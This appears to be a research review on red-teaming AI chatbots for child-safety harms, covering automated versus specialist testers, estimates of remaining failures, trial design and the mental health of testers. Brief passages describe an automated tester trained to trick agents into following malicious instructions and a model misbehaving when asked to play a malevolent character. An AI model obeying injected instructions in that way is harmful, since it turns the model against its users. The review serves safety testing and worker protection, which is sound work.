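Written knowledge goes out of date. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a summary of their paper, that fixed sets of tests quickly become outdated as offenders develop new strategies. The Technology Coalition shares this concern about relying on fixed prompts. Four major red-teaming datasets compared by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues date from 2022 to 2024, before the IWF saw AI-generated abuse videos in large numbers.

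Written risk descriptions go out of date, and someone has to be paid to revise them. An investigator's knowledge also goes out of date, but a team can phone a serving investigator and ask what has changed this month. A developer could give each risk description an expiry date, after which a specialist must update or withdraw it.

Published advice is also incomplete on purpose. A leaflet for parents lists warning signs but leaves out anything that would help an offender, so scenarios based on it will be just as vague. A specialist can privately give the team a fuller written account, but then the company has a document that an offender would want to steal, and the law may restrict who can hold it.

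Context is hard to write down as well. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the people who build test datasets tend to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. In grooming, these details often determine whether a message is harmful. For example, "Did you get home safely?" is a kind question from a child's aunt but a worrying one from a man the child met online last week.

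Specialists may never write down some of their expertise because they don't know they have it. An experienced investigator may sense that a conversation is going wrong before being able to explain why. The team could show the investigator pairs of test conversations, ask which is more worrying and keep asking for reasons. This would recover some of this knowledge, though it would involve a little exposure for someone already used to the subject.

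### Programs against human testers

Software can now beat people at some kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that OpenAI trained to trick AI agents into following malicious instructions. On scenarios from a 2025 security challenge, it found substantially more successful attacks than human red teamers did. Wallace and colleagues add that this result doesn't make it better at everything, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

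This is good evidence that programs can take over much of the probing, but it doesn't show that they can replace abuse specialists. The challenge supplied the scenarios, and writing those depends most on knowledge of abuse. Success was also easier to define, because checking whether an agent has leaked a file is much simpler than judging whether a friendly paragraph would help someone groom a child. An automated tester that learns from a grader's scores will also learn the grader's mistakes. If the grader misunderstands grooming, the tester will become very good at finding responses that the grader wrongly counts as failures.

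*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also describes people as valuable for finding new kinds of attack, and quotes Anthropic's view that red teaming can be a precursor to automated, quantitative tests. Starting with people and then automating seems right for child safety too, because a person who discovers a new failure can describe it once and a program can check every later model for it.

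### How much of each job a program can do

| Job | What programs can do now | What still needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing scenarios | Turn one description into hundreds of variants | Choosing the risks, writing the descriptions and spotting new tactics |
| Probing the system | Run most text tests, including long conversations | Exploring new features and following up surprises |
| Grading outputs | Sort the clear passes and failures | Labelling examples, checking samples and deciding hard cases |
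| Advising on fixes | Retest the system and supply examples for retraining | Judging whether a fix deals with the harm |

Probing text systems is the easiest job to automate. Design and advice are the hardest, but they involve little contact with harmful outputs. A developer can therefore automate most of its testing and still consult survivors and interview former offenders.

Grading is harder because once software has removed the easy cases, the remaining ones are severe, ambiguous or both. Human graders will read far fewer conversations, but the average conversation will be worse. Protections such as blurring images can help, but they do little for someone who has to read a long exchange closely.

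Exposing as few people as possible may therefore be the wrong target. If the team in the earlier example gives all 500 conversations to one grader, it exposes the fewest people but probably does that person the most harm. Ten graders could read 50 each. A developer should automate enough to keep the total number of conversations people read low, then limit each person's share, even if that means training a few more people.

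## Do specialists find failures that other testers miss?

Proposals to recruit specialists assume that knowledge of abuse improves a test. Specialists might find more failures in the same time, find different failures, or judge more accurately whether a response is a failure. These advantages call for different hires. A developer that wants a longer list of failures may need someone who is good at manipulating chatbots. If the developer can't tell effective grooming advice from harmless chat, it may only need an investigator to grade conversations for a few days.

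Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave abuse specialists and other testers the same system and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from research on gang violence, mental health, partner abuse and religion, and most of it is about judging responses rather than finding failures.

### Finding more failures

Anthropic's early crowdworker project is one of the best-documented examples of testing by people recruited without regard to expertise. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, and that about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much better than others at getting harmful responses. Because Anthropic paid by the task, some also padded their numbers with templates, such as asking for insults about one group after another, so a high count partly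 reflected stamina and pay.

Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the model would behave badly if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that was absent from the crowdworkers' data. But the staff's advantage was probably their knowledge of language models rather than of abuse. The project also provides little evidence about child safety, because child abuse was one of the less common topics. That is unsurprising given that Anthropic had encouraged workers to choose subjects they could tolerate.

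OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated tester, has beaten human red teamers at one kind of attack. If testers are judged only by failures found per hour, a retired detective with a week's practice may well rank last.

Comparing the counts from published exercises won't settle the question either, because the instructions given to testers can change those counts. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in 13 ways, including the expertise they asked for. They then had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of the instructions against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. They also succeeded more often with very general or very specific descriptions of the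 risk than with descriptions in between. People may respond to instructions differently from a program, but a company that briefs its specialists more carefully than its generalists could easily mistake the effect of the briefing for the effect of expertise.

### Finding different failures

A better argument for specialists is that they think of different things to test. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research where 11 Jewish, Muslim and Christian leaders tested ChatGPT with 738 prompts across 126 scenarios. The leaders worried about different things than a security tester would, though most of their techniques would have been familiar to one. Some leaders struggled at first to think of anything malicious to ask.

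The faith leaders noticed that ChatGPT would pray for one team's priest but not for the rabbi working beside him. It often accepted scripture they had made up. It also kept users talking when the faith leaders thought it should have sent them to a person. Many of the harms they described affected communities as well as individuals. Fabricated scripture could serve as propaganda against a religion, and a violent husband could use an AI-written religious ruling to control his wife. A faith leader who might have reported the abuse would then never hear about it.

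Lutz and Weyl tested whether standard tools would catch such problems. They turned the workshop's scenarios into 671 prompts, ran them on GPT-4o, an older model, and scored the responses with Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 89 responses (13%) scored above zero. The filters flagged nothing when a user wanted to max out credit cards before the end of the world, or when a user claimed to hear Jesus's voice clearly but said others called it mental illness. Lutz and Weyl also scored the responses using rules based on the faith leaders' concerns, and found that only 22.7% directed the user to human help.

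The 13% figure makes the filters look worse than they were, because many of the prompts were ordinary questions about theology or history that contained nothing for a filter to catch. More importantly, no other group tested the same chatbot, and social workers, for example, might also have noticed that it rarely referred anyone to a person. The workshop is good evidence that people with unusual knowledge can add subjects to a test plan, but not that other testers would have missed those subjects.

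Other research suggests that background may affect what people look for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the academic discipline of people who build red-teaming datasets influenced whether they treated the task as open exploration or as sorting responses into categories. A team of former detectives would therefore probably write a different test plan from a team of engineers, though it could be worse or better.

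Sometimes automated tests find a failure and a specialist explains why it matters. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients in automated tests rated a Character.AI chatbot highly but had many bad outcomes. Mental health professionals thought this kind of result was hard to get any other way. One clinician recognised the pattern from the start of their career, when clients liked them but didn't get better. An engineer might have noticed only the high ratings.

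### Judging responses

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) directly compared local experts with social work students as graders. Two people from each group labelled the same 1,851 tweets with images, posted by young people in Chicago with apparent gang connections. A violence prevention organisation chose the experts, and the researchers deliberately gave them no definitions. The students first spent a week observing Twitter users and then practised on 100 posts. The table shows how closely the labels matched, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

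| Who is compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two local experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Students with experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The experts agreed with each other much more than the students did about aggression, but less about loss, which meant grief or the death or imprisonment of someone close. Agreement within the two groups hardly differed for substance use. The experts could tell a hand sign that showed loyalty to a gang from one that insulted it, and they recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison. But they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident, perhaps because they worked quickly.

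With only two people in each group, one careless student could account for much of the gap. Two experts from the same neighbourhood may also agree because they share a mistake. The pattern still makes sense, because local knowledge seemed to help most with aggression, the category people found hardest to agree on. In the same project, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) report in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* that at least one person saw aggression in 457 tweets but a majority did in only 185, compared with 397 and 308 for loss.

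Grooming probably resembles aggression in this respect, because the same friendly message can be innocent or dangerous depending on who sends it. A sexually explicit picture is easier for anyone to recognise. If the comparison holds, investigators should be most useful for grading long conversations and least useful for obvious images.

A Google study of AI-generated images partly supports this. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared raters trained in safety policies with 630 lay raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities. On average, five trained raters and 32 lay raters judged each of about 1,000 images. For a quarter of the images, most of the trained raters saw no problem but the lay raters did. The two groups disagreed most about bias, and noticeably less about sexual or violent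 content. However, the trained raters' expertise was in a company's rules, which makes them more like trust and safety staff than like investigators or survivors. If the rules left out a kind of bias, people trained to apply them would miss it.

Expertise doesn't consistently make graders stricter or more lenient. Rastogi and colleagues report that experts leaned more towards "unsafe" than other graders did in an earlier collection of chatbot conversations, which *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) cites a study by Zeerak Waseem in which amateurs were more likely than experts to wrongly label something as hate speech. An AI company that used amateurs to grade conversations about child safety might therefore block too many worried parents as well as miss some offenders.

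Amateurs can also do quite well. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), two experts relabelled 1,585 tweets that crowdworkers had disagreed on. Where the experts agreed, the crowd's combined label matched theirs about 84% of the time. That is a good result for difficult cases, although the other 16% could include the most important ones.

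### When experts disagree

Even highly qualified graders may disagree about what a good response is. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same instructions, but their agreement scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 minimum researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

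More training might not have helped much, because the disagreement wasn't random. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained that they had rated with different priorities, such as immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural background. An average of their scores would represent none of these views. The study had no lay raters, so it doesn't show whether psychiatrists are better raters than other people. It does suggest that a company with one expert grader is adopting that person's priorities, perhaps without realising it.

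Experts agree much better when they can check facts. Prakash and colleagues, who studied chatbot advice for people abused by their partners, first developed detailed grading rules and agreed on trustworthy sources for each question. Two researchers then graded 30 answers separately, with agreement scores of 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. (This is a different statistic from the one in the psychiatrists' study, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

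The errors listed by Prakash and colleagues show what domain knowledge can add. The chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, in 21 cases where it wouldn't have helped, such as when spyware was already on the phone. In 19 cases they suggested securing the home Wi-Fi even though the abuser evidently lived there or had spyware installed. Both suggestions sound sensible, and a grader who knew nothing about partner abuse might well have passed them, but the researchers didn't have such graders review the answers.

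Wording can also affect grades. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm, and rated another with the same meaning 0. That was one person rating one pair, but 16.7% of all ratings of equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points. Annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare experts with other people, so specialists may be more consistent. A developer can check by giving each grader some items twice, worded differently.

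### What the overlap shows

When two groups test the same system, the number of failures they both find helps estimate how many remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If most do, the lake can't contain many more fish. Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults are left in a program. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the simplest formula, which estimates the total by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number caught both times.

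Suppose generalists find 40 distinct failures in a chatbot and specialists find 30, and both groups find 12 of the same ones. The generalists have found 12 of the specialists' 30, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all the failures, the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the groups have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain.

Now suppose 24 failures are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, and the groups have found 46 of them. The specialists look less useful because they added only 6 failures instead of 18, but the developer is much closer to having found everything.

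The formula assumes that whether one group finds a failure doesn't change the chance that the other group will find it. Groups with different backgrounds are likely to break this assumption. If the generalists spend most of their time on image editing and the specialists spend most of theirs on long conversations, their lists will overlap little even if each group has found nearly everything in its own area. The chatbot might have exactly 58 failures, all of them found, and the formula would still give an estimate of 100.

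*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports this problem in an estimate of the number of citations in a mathematical text. One search looked for results cited by label and another for results cited by name. Authors tend to use one or the other, so the searches shared few citations and the estimated total was too high. An estimate can also be too low if some failures are so easy to find that everyone finds them, which makes the overlap large. The estimate is therefore least reliable when specialists look where nobody else does, as their supporters hope they will.

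The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the number of shared failures. If two of the 12 turn out to be different failures, it rises from 100 to 120. The team therefore needs to decide before testing starts when two failures count as the same. For example, bad grooming advice in English and in Tagalog could count as one failure or two.

Looking within a single group avoids some of these difficulties. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, describes how to estimate the minimum total number of failures from how many were found only once or twice. Suppose that, of the generalists' 40 failures, 20 were each found by only one tester and another 10 by exactly two. The estimated minimum total is 40 + 20² / (2 × 10) = 60, so more generalists would probably find at least 20 further failures without any specialists.

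### A fair trial

The last calculation shows why a trial would have to compare specialists with a second team of generalists. If specialists found 18 failures that the first team missed, that alone wouldn't be a good reason to hire them, because a second team of generalists would have found some new failures too.

A developer could test this with one fixed version of a chatbot, its usual filters switched on, and these groups:

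| Group | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Generalist red teamers | The starting point for comparison |
| A second team of generalists | How many new failures any extra team would find |
| Former investigators | Whether casework helps |
| Trust and safety professionals | Whether experience of product misuse helps |
| Clinicians and child-protection workers | Whether knowledge of children's reactions helps |
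| Survivors with testing experience who want to probe | Whether having experienced abuse helps |
| Generalists with written descriptions by specialists | Whether the knowledge still works on paper |
| Generalists with summaries of interviews with former offenders | Whether offenders' knowledge helps without employing them |
| An automated tester with the same specialist descriptions | How much of the testing needs people |

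Each group should be large enough that one gifted tester can't decide the result, which could easily happen if abilities vary as much as they did in Anthropic's crowdworker project. With 15 people in each of the eight human groups and 20 hours of testing per person, the trial would take 2,400 hours, or about 14 months of full-time work for one person. A large AI company can afford that. Since investigators cost more per hour than most generalists, the company should also report the cost of finding each new failure.

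All the groups would need the same instructions, the same short course on testing chatbots and the same list of risks. The only extra material for some groups should be the written descriptions. The organisers should also check people's claims of expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5% and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students with a background in English scored 80.8%. This is probably because the recruitment platform's question about expertise was too vague, and "experience in child safety" could be just as vague.

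Graders shouldn't know which group produced a conversation. Removing names may not be enough, because a former detective may write like one. The organisers could ask graders to guess each tester's background and check whether the guesses are better than chance. Graders should come from several professions, because a panel of only investigators would probably favour the failures investigators look for. At least three people should grade each conversation, and the results should show their disagreements as well as the majority verdict.

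Finding failures and judging them need separate tests. After the testing ends, members of every human group could grade the same 200 conversations, some harmless and some repeated in different words. The organisers should plant factual errors in a few, such as a helpline that doesn't exist, so that some of the grades are plainly right or wrong. On other questions, such as whether a reply would frighten a child into silence, the organisers can show how the professions differ but can't always say which is correct.

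An organisation that doesn't sell red teaming should run the trial and commit in advance to publishing the result. It could publish the number of failures, their severity and the overlap between groups without releasing any prompts. It should then repeat the trial on a second product, since investigators might do well on a chatbot but add little when testing an image editor.

The most useful comparison may be between the investigators and the generalists who worked only from written descriptions. If both groups do equally well, a developer can pay investigators for a few days of writing and spare them the testing. If the investigators find serious failures that the generalists repeatedly miss, the developer has a good reason to have investigators test the system.

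## What the work does to testers, and what protects them

Investigators hired to test a developer's chatbot may have to try to get it to coach child abusers, perhaps for months. Few researchers have studied how this work affects people. The evidence is much better for two older jobs, moderating online content and investigating online child abuse for the police.

### Content moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the about 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and a third reached a score associated with clinical depression. Just over a third said their work exposed them to CSAM.

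In an earlier survey of anonymous volunteers online, 34.6% had scored moderate to severe. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because distressed people have more reason to answer an open survey. But this company may also treat its moderators better than most or show them milder material. The survey had no comparison group outside moderation, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the job. Of the 89 participants who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their wellbeing.

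Lawsuits describe much worse harm. Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator, sued the company in California in 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided how many moderators the work had harmed. The Verge reported that the settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in the United States. The average was about $4,600 per person before legal fees. Each would receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to mute videos by default and to provide weekly sessions with a licensed professional for moderators who regularly saw disturbing content.

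In December 2024 The Guardian reported on 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya who were suing Meta and its contractor Samasource. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had examined them for the case and diagnosed all of them with PTSD, in most cases severe, along with anxiety and depression. Many had left the job more than a year earlier. Since they were all pursuing a legal claim, the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. They had also lost their jobs in a bitter dispute, which could have contributed to their anxiety and depression. But the diagnoses are still a warning that serious symptoms can last long after people stop viewing disturbing material.

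*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in Barcelona with PTSD linked to content moderation, and Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the job.

### Police who investigate online child abuse

*Protecting the Protectors* (Conway, Redmond and colleagues, 2024), the largest UK study, surveyed 661 police officers and civilian staff who worked with CSAM. It compared their results with an earlier survey of about 40,000 UK police, some of whom had recently experienced a traumatic event.

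| Probable condition | CSAM investigators | UK police overall | UK police with recent trauma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 27.7% | 9.8% | 17.8% |
| Anxiety disorder | 24.2% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| PTSD, including complex PTSD | 8.7% | 3.9% | 27% |

The two surveys measured anxiety and PTSD with different questionnaires, so only the depression figures are closely comparable. The depression rate was almost three times that of other police. PTSD, which most people would probably expect to be the main problem, was much less common than among police with recent trauma. An employer that watches only for flashbacks and nightmares could therefore miss most of the people who are unwell.

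Commanding officers emailed the invitations, and nearly everyone who replied was still doing the job. People who had become too ill to work were mostly missing. That would make the rates too low, although staff with a grievance may have been keener to reply, which would raise them.

*Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Most of these police did not have severe symptoms of any kind, though about 20% to 30% did, depending on the sample. In one Australian study, 30 of 32 investigators said the work had done them no substantial harm and that they would recommend it. Comparisons with other groups conflict. One study found more burnout and secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms caused by exposure to what happened to other people) among investigators than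 among social workers, while another found that investigators' wellbeing was about the same as that of other police and better than that of Australian adults in general. Several of the 33 studies used the same data, so together they provide less evidence than 33 independent studies would.

Some investigators need help even without a diagnosis. In *A behavioral health needs assessment and general psychological well‐being*, Tyagi and Seigfried‐Spellar (2025) surveyed 94 people who examine digital evidence and found that 36% had sought counselling for work-related stress.

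A developer that recruits serving investigators should expect that most are coping but perhaps a quarter are not. That share could be higher among former investigators, since some will have left because of what they saw.

### Playing the abuser

Moderators and police mostly look at material other people have made. A red teamer has to think of a harmful request, write it in the voice of someone who means it, and keep trying until the system complies. If the test succeeds, the tester has personally obtained an answer that could help someone hurt a child.

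In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Sachin Pendse and colleagues argue that this makes red teaming a different kind of work with its own risks. They worry especially about moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest values. They argue largely by analogy with actors, who play malicious characters; therapists, who think constantly about harm; conflict photographers, who document it; and content moderators, who review it repeatedly.

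Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical students began to have the symptoms they had performed, and others confused a character's thoughts with their own. Pendse and colleagues also cite research finding that US veterans who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen.

A red teamer doesn't kill anyone and knows that the chatbot is a machine, but a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment suggests that knowing this may not prevent stress. Participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They became anxious even though they knew she wasn't real. Their physical stress response was weaker when she communicated only by text, but it was still present. However, a stressful hour in a laboratory is very different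 from an illness, and a tester who is trying to protect children may feel less guilty than someone who gives shocks because a researcher told them to. The analogies are a good reason to look for moral injury among red teamers, but they can't show how common it is.

There is little direct evidence of how red teaming affects testers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. One red teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then shared the language with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Interviewees also described intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Across the whole survey,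 however, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, and people rated their sleep as fair to good on average. Nine red teamers are too few to estimate how common illness is among people who do this work.

Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote about their own red teaming in the Boston Globe in January 2024. They expected to remember a picture of a dead face for "way too long", and said the work took a deep emotional toll. By contrast, the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early project generally felt positive about their tasks, but few of them tested for child abuse, so their experience is weak evidence of how that work affects people who do it full time.

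Working only with text does not make the job safe either. In January 2023 TIME reported on Kenyan workers who labelled passages for OpenAI, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, so that software could learn to detect such material. The contractor Sama paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers whom TIME interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. A red teamer who tests a chatbot for grooming will read similar passages, although the Kenyan workers only labelled text and did not play offenders.

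### Disturbing content or a bad job?

Findings are inconsistent on whether seeing more abuse material makes people more unwell. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who encountered distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who encountered it weekly or monthly. But Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, found little sign of this among 500 people in US law enforcement and related work. Neither their years on such cases nor the number of days a month they viewed the material made a difference. The main exception was violent material, which was associated with slightly more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

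Part of the disagreement may come from the questions each study asked. Spence and DeMarco asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing, and a person who is already depressed will probably find more content distressing. Mitchell and colleagues asked about days, images and videos, and those answers depend less on mood. But their survey would have missed people who had seen a great deal and quit.

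Management seems to matter at least as much as content. In the UK police survey, people who felt successful and supported at work had less depression, anxiety and PTSD. This link was more than twice as strong as the links between these conditions and viewing CSAM or dealing with victims and perpetrators. People who felt betrayed by colleagues or their institution had particularly poor mental health. Some of the link with support may exist because depression can make people feel unsupported.

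A red team could easily reproduce these conditions. Some of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had seen leaders stop a test or hint that the red team should lose. A tester who spends weeks getting grooming advice from a chatbot, then sees the company release the chatbot anyway, may feel complicit and betrayed. Delaying the launch might fix that in a way that better counselling wouldn't.

Work targets can also be harmful. Several content workers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt pressed to work long hours because their employers measured them by time or volume. In the survey, people who spent more uninterrupted hours on content each day tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43). Those hours could account for at most about 18% of the differences in sleep, and the correlation doesn't show how much of that is due to the content rather than the long day.

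People who work on AI safety may also worry about where the technology is heading, which is a third problem. A company that asks its testers only whether they are stressed won't know whether to blur the images, hire more staff or change how it makes decisions. It should ask separately about the content, the workload, the management and fears about AI.

### Who is at greater risk

Lundmark and colleagues cite a study in which investigators who had earlier trauma or were parents were at particular risk. The finding about parents may not hold everywhere, because Conway and colleagues found no difference in parents' mental health. Four studies in the review found that women fared somewhat worse than men, though none established why. These are average differences, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular woman, parent or survivor can do the job. Adult survivors also have a strong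 claim to weigh the risk for themselves.

Experience may help, since some studies suggest that stress falls as investigators get used to the material. But the people who found it unbearable will have left, so those who remain look tougher than the average recruit. Getting used to abuse can also lead to mistakes. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that being hardened to harmful content "can cloud" a person's judgement. An experienced grader who no longer finds a grooming message alarming may mark it as safe.

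Secrecy makes it harder for testers to recover. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, non-disclosure agreements have kept workers from speaking about their conditions, and red teamers may also avoid telling their families about the work to avoid upsetting them. A former police officer who used to discuss cases with a whole unit might be allowed to discuss the work with only two colleagues at an AI company. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers at different companies could talk about how the work feels without revealing what they found, since the agreements may not cover feelings. A company could remove the doubt by explicitly allowing these conversations in the contract, along with the right to speak freely to a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

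Contractors have less protection, which is a serious problem in a profession that relies on consultants, crowdworkers and outsourcing firms. Pendse and colleagues retell the story of a moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist because her health insurance didn't cover it. Someone on a three-month contract may also keep quiet about nightmares for fear that it won't be renewed.

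A sense of purpose seems to protect people. In the US survey, investigators who more often learned how their cases ended had better mental health. Red teamers, however, will never meet the children a better filter protected. The company can at least tell them what it fixed because of their work, as Pendse and colleagues recommend. If it fixed nothing, it should say so and explain why, because they will probably find out.

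### Altering images and sound

Companies can offer many protections, but researchers have tested few of them in these jobs. None of the 33 police studies in the review tested whether a protective measure worked. *Coping with the toll of child sexual abuse investigations* adds that outsiders have done little to evaluate police wellbeing schemes in England and Wales.

Blurring and greyscale are exceptions, and the results are mixed. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports on real moderators who worked with ordinary images for two weeks and then with altered ones for two weeks. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings afterwards. The 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer positive feelings and found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings, although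 the study was probably too small to detect a modest effect.

Control over the blur may matter more than the blur itself. In another experiment, participants acting as moderators ended in a better mood if they could adjust the blur with a slider than if they saw unblurred images, but a fixed blur made no such difference. Lewitzka and colleagues also suggest that people may imagine something worse than what is hidden. A mood questionnaire at the end of a session can't rule out nightmares a month later, so companies should treat these tools as optional aids rather than proof of a safe workplace.

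Correlations about such tools can easily mislead. In the US police survey, investigators who made images smaller had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who didn't. This is probably because people who were already struggling shrank the images to cope, not because shrinking them caused the symptoms.

Lundmark and colleagues reviewed studies in which investigators found video with sound more distressing than still pictures. In the US survey, investigators who turned the sound down or off had slightly better wellbeing. A team testing a voice chatbot could read transcripts first and listen only when tone matters.

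None of this helps much with text, but giving testers prepared prompts might. A red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a ready-made list was reassuring because they could think, "I didn't come up with this." Nobody has tested whether the relief lasts. Automating the probing would spare testers more distress than prepared prompts would.

A red teamer in the same study played Tetris after seeing a disturbing image. In 2018, Lalitha Iyadurai, Emily Holmes and colleagues published a trial of this remedy with 71 people who had just been in road accidents. Those who briefly recalled the accident and then played Tetris in the hospital had 62% fewer intrusive memories over the following week than those who did another simple task. A car crash is very different from a chatbot's reply, but the game costs almost nothing and a company could easily repeat the trial with its own testers.

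### Time limits, breaks and rotation

No study has found a safe number of hours. The red teamers Zhang and colleagues surveyed spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Most people in the survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content. These figures describe what people did, so they can't show that 15 hours is safe.

The evidence that breaks help is correlational. In one survey, US investigators who took breaks from the material had slightly fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The survey found no link between mental health and formal time limits or rotation, but only 21 of the 500 participants worked somewhere that had them, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

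Time limits are still sensible, because tired testers make more mistakes and a limit lets them stop without asking a manager. But the quota has to be reduced along with the hours, or testers will read faster to meet it.

When a company rotates a specialist in child exploitation to testing for tax fraud, it loses the use of the knowledge it hired that person for. It could instead vary the tasks within the subject, with a week of probing followed by a week of writing guidance or checking fixes. Pendse and colleagues similarly recommend keeping each person's work varied, an idea they borrow from research on social workers, but nobody has tested it on red teamers.

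### Leaving the role

Actors have routines for stepping out of character, which they call de-roling. They might move to another room or name the ways they differ from the character. In a debriefing, they talk with others about how playing the part felt.

Pendse and colleagues adapt these routines for red teamers, many of whom work alone at home. A tester could use a separate computer profile and chat application for testing, and close both at the end of a session. Conflict journalists also have rituals, such as imagining a raincoat or a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Some actors are told to think of their character as a friend, but this suits child abuse testing badly because few people will want to befriend an abuser they have just played. Pendse and colleagues prefer that testers think of the character as a separate person they work alongside.

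All of these practices are recommended by analogy. They cost little and seem unlikely to hurt anyone, so a company may as well offer them, but it shouldn't use a ten-minute ritual to justify a longer session. Testers who find the raincoat silly should be free to skip it.

### Colleagues and counsellors

People in these jobs often say that colleagues help most. In the US survey, investigators who talked to others on the same case had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. So did those whose agencies held staff meetings to discuss reactions to the material, although only 11% had such meetings. An earlier survey of moderators also found less distress among those who talked to colleagues.

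Formal schemes have a weaker record. In a trial published in 2010, Neil Greenberg and colleagues trained sailors on some Royal Navy ships to look out for traumatised crewmates, and found no significant improvement in mental health compared with other ships. Single, compulsory debriefings may even do harm. In 2002 the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed one-off sessions held soon after a traumatic event. It found that they did not prevent PTSD and recommended against making people attend. A weekly conversation that anyone can skip is a better model for a red team.

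Relying on colleagues alone for support is unfair to them. Most of the companies whose testers Ren et al. interviewed offered no formal psychological support, so testers looked after one another or stayed silent. One felt he was adding to his colleagues' distress. Another recalled that the company had made testers responsible for their own mental health.

Counselling is common elsewhere, but many people don't use it. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, and 72% had used it. Among the red teamers, five out of nine had. One content worker thought the sessions were a waste because the rules prevented discussion of problems outside work. Another found group therapy helpful because others were having the same experiences.

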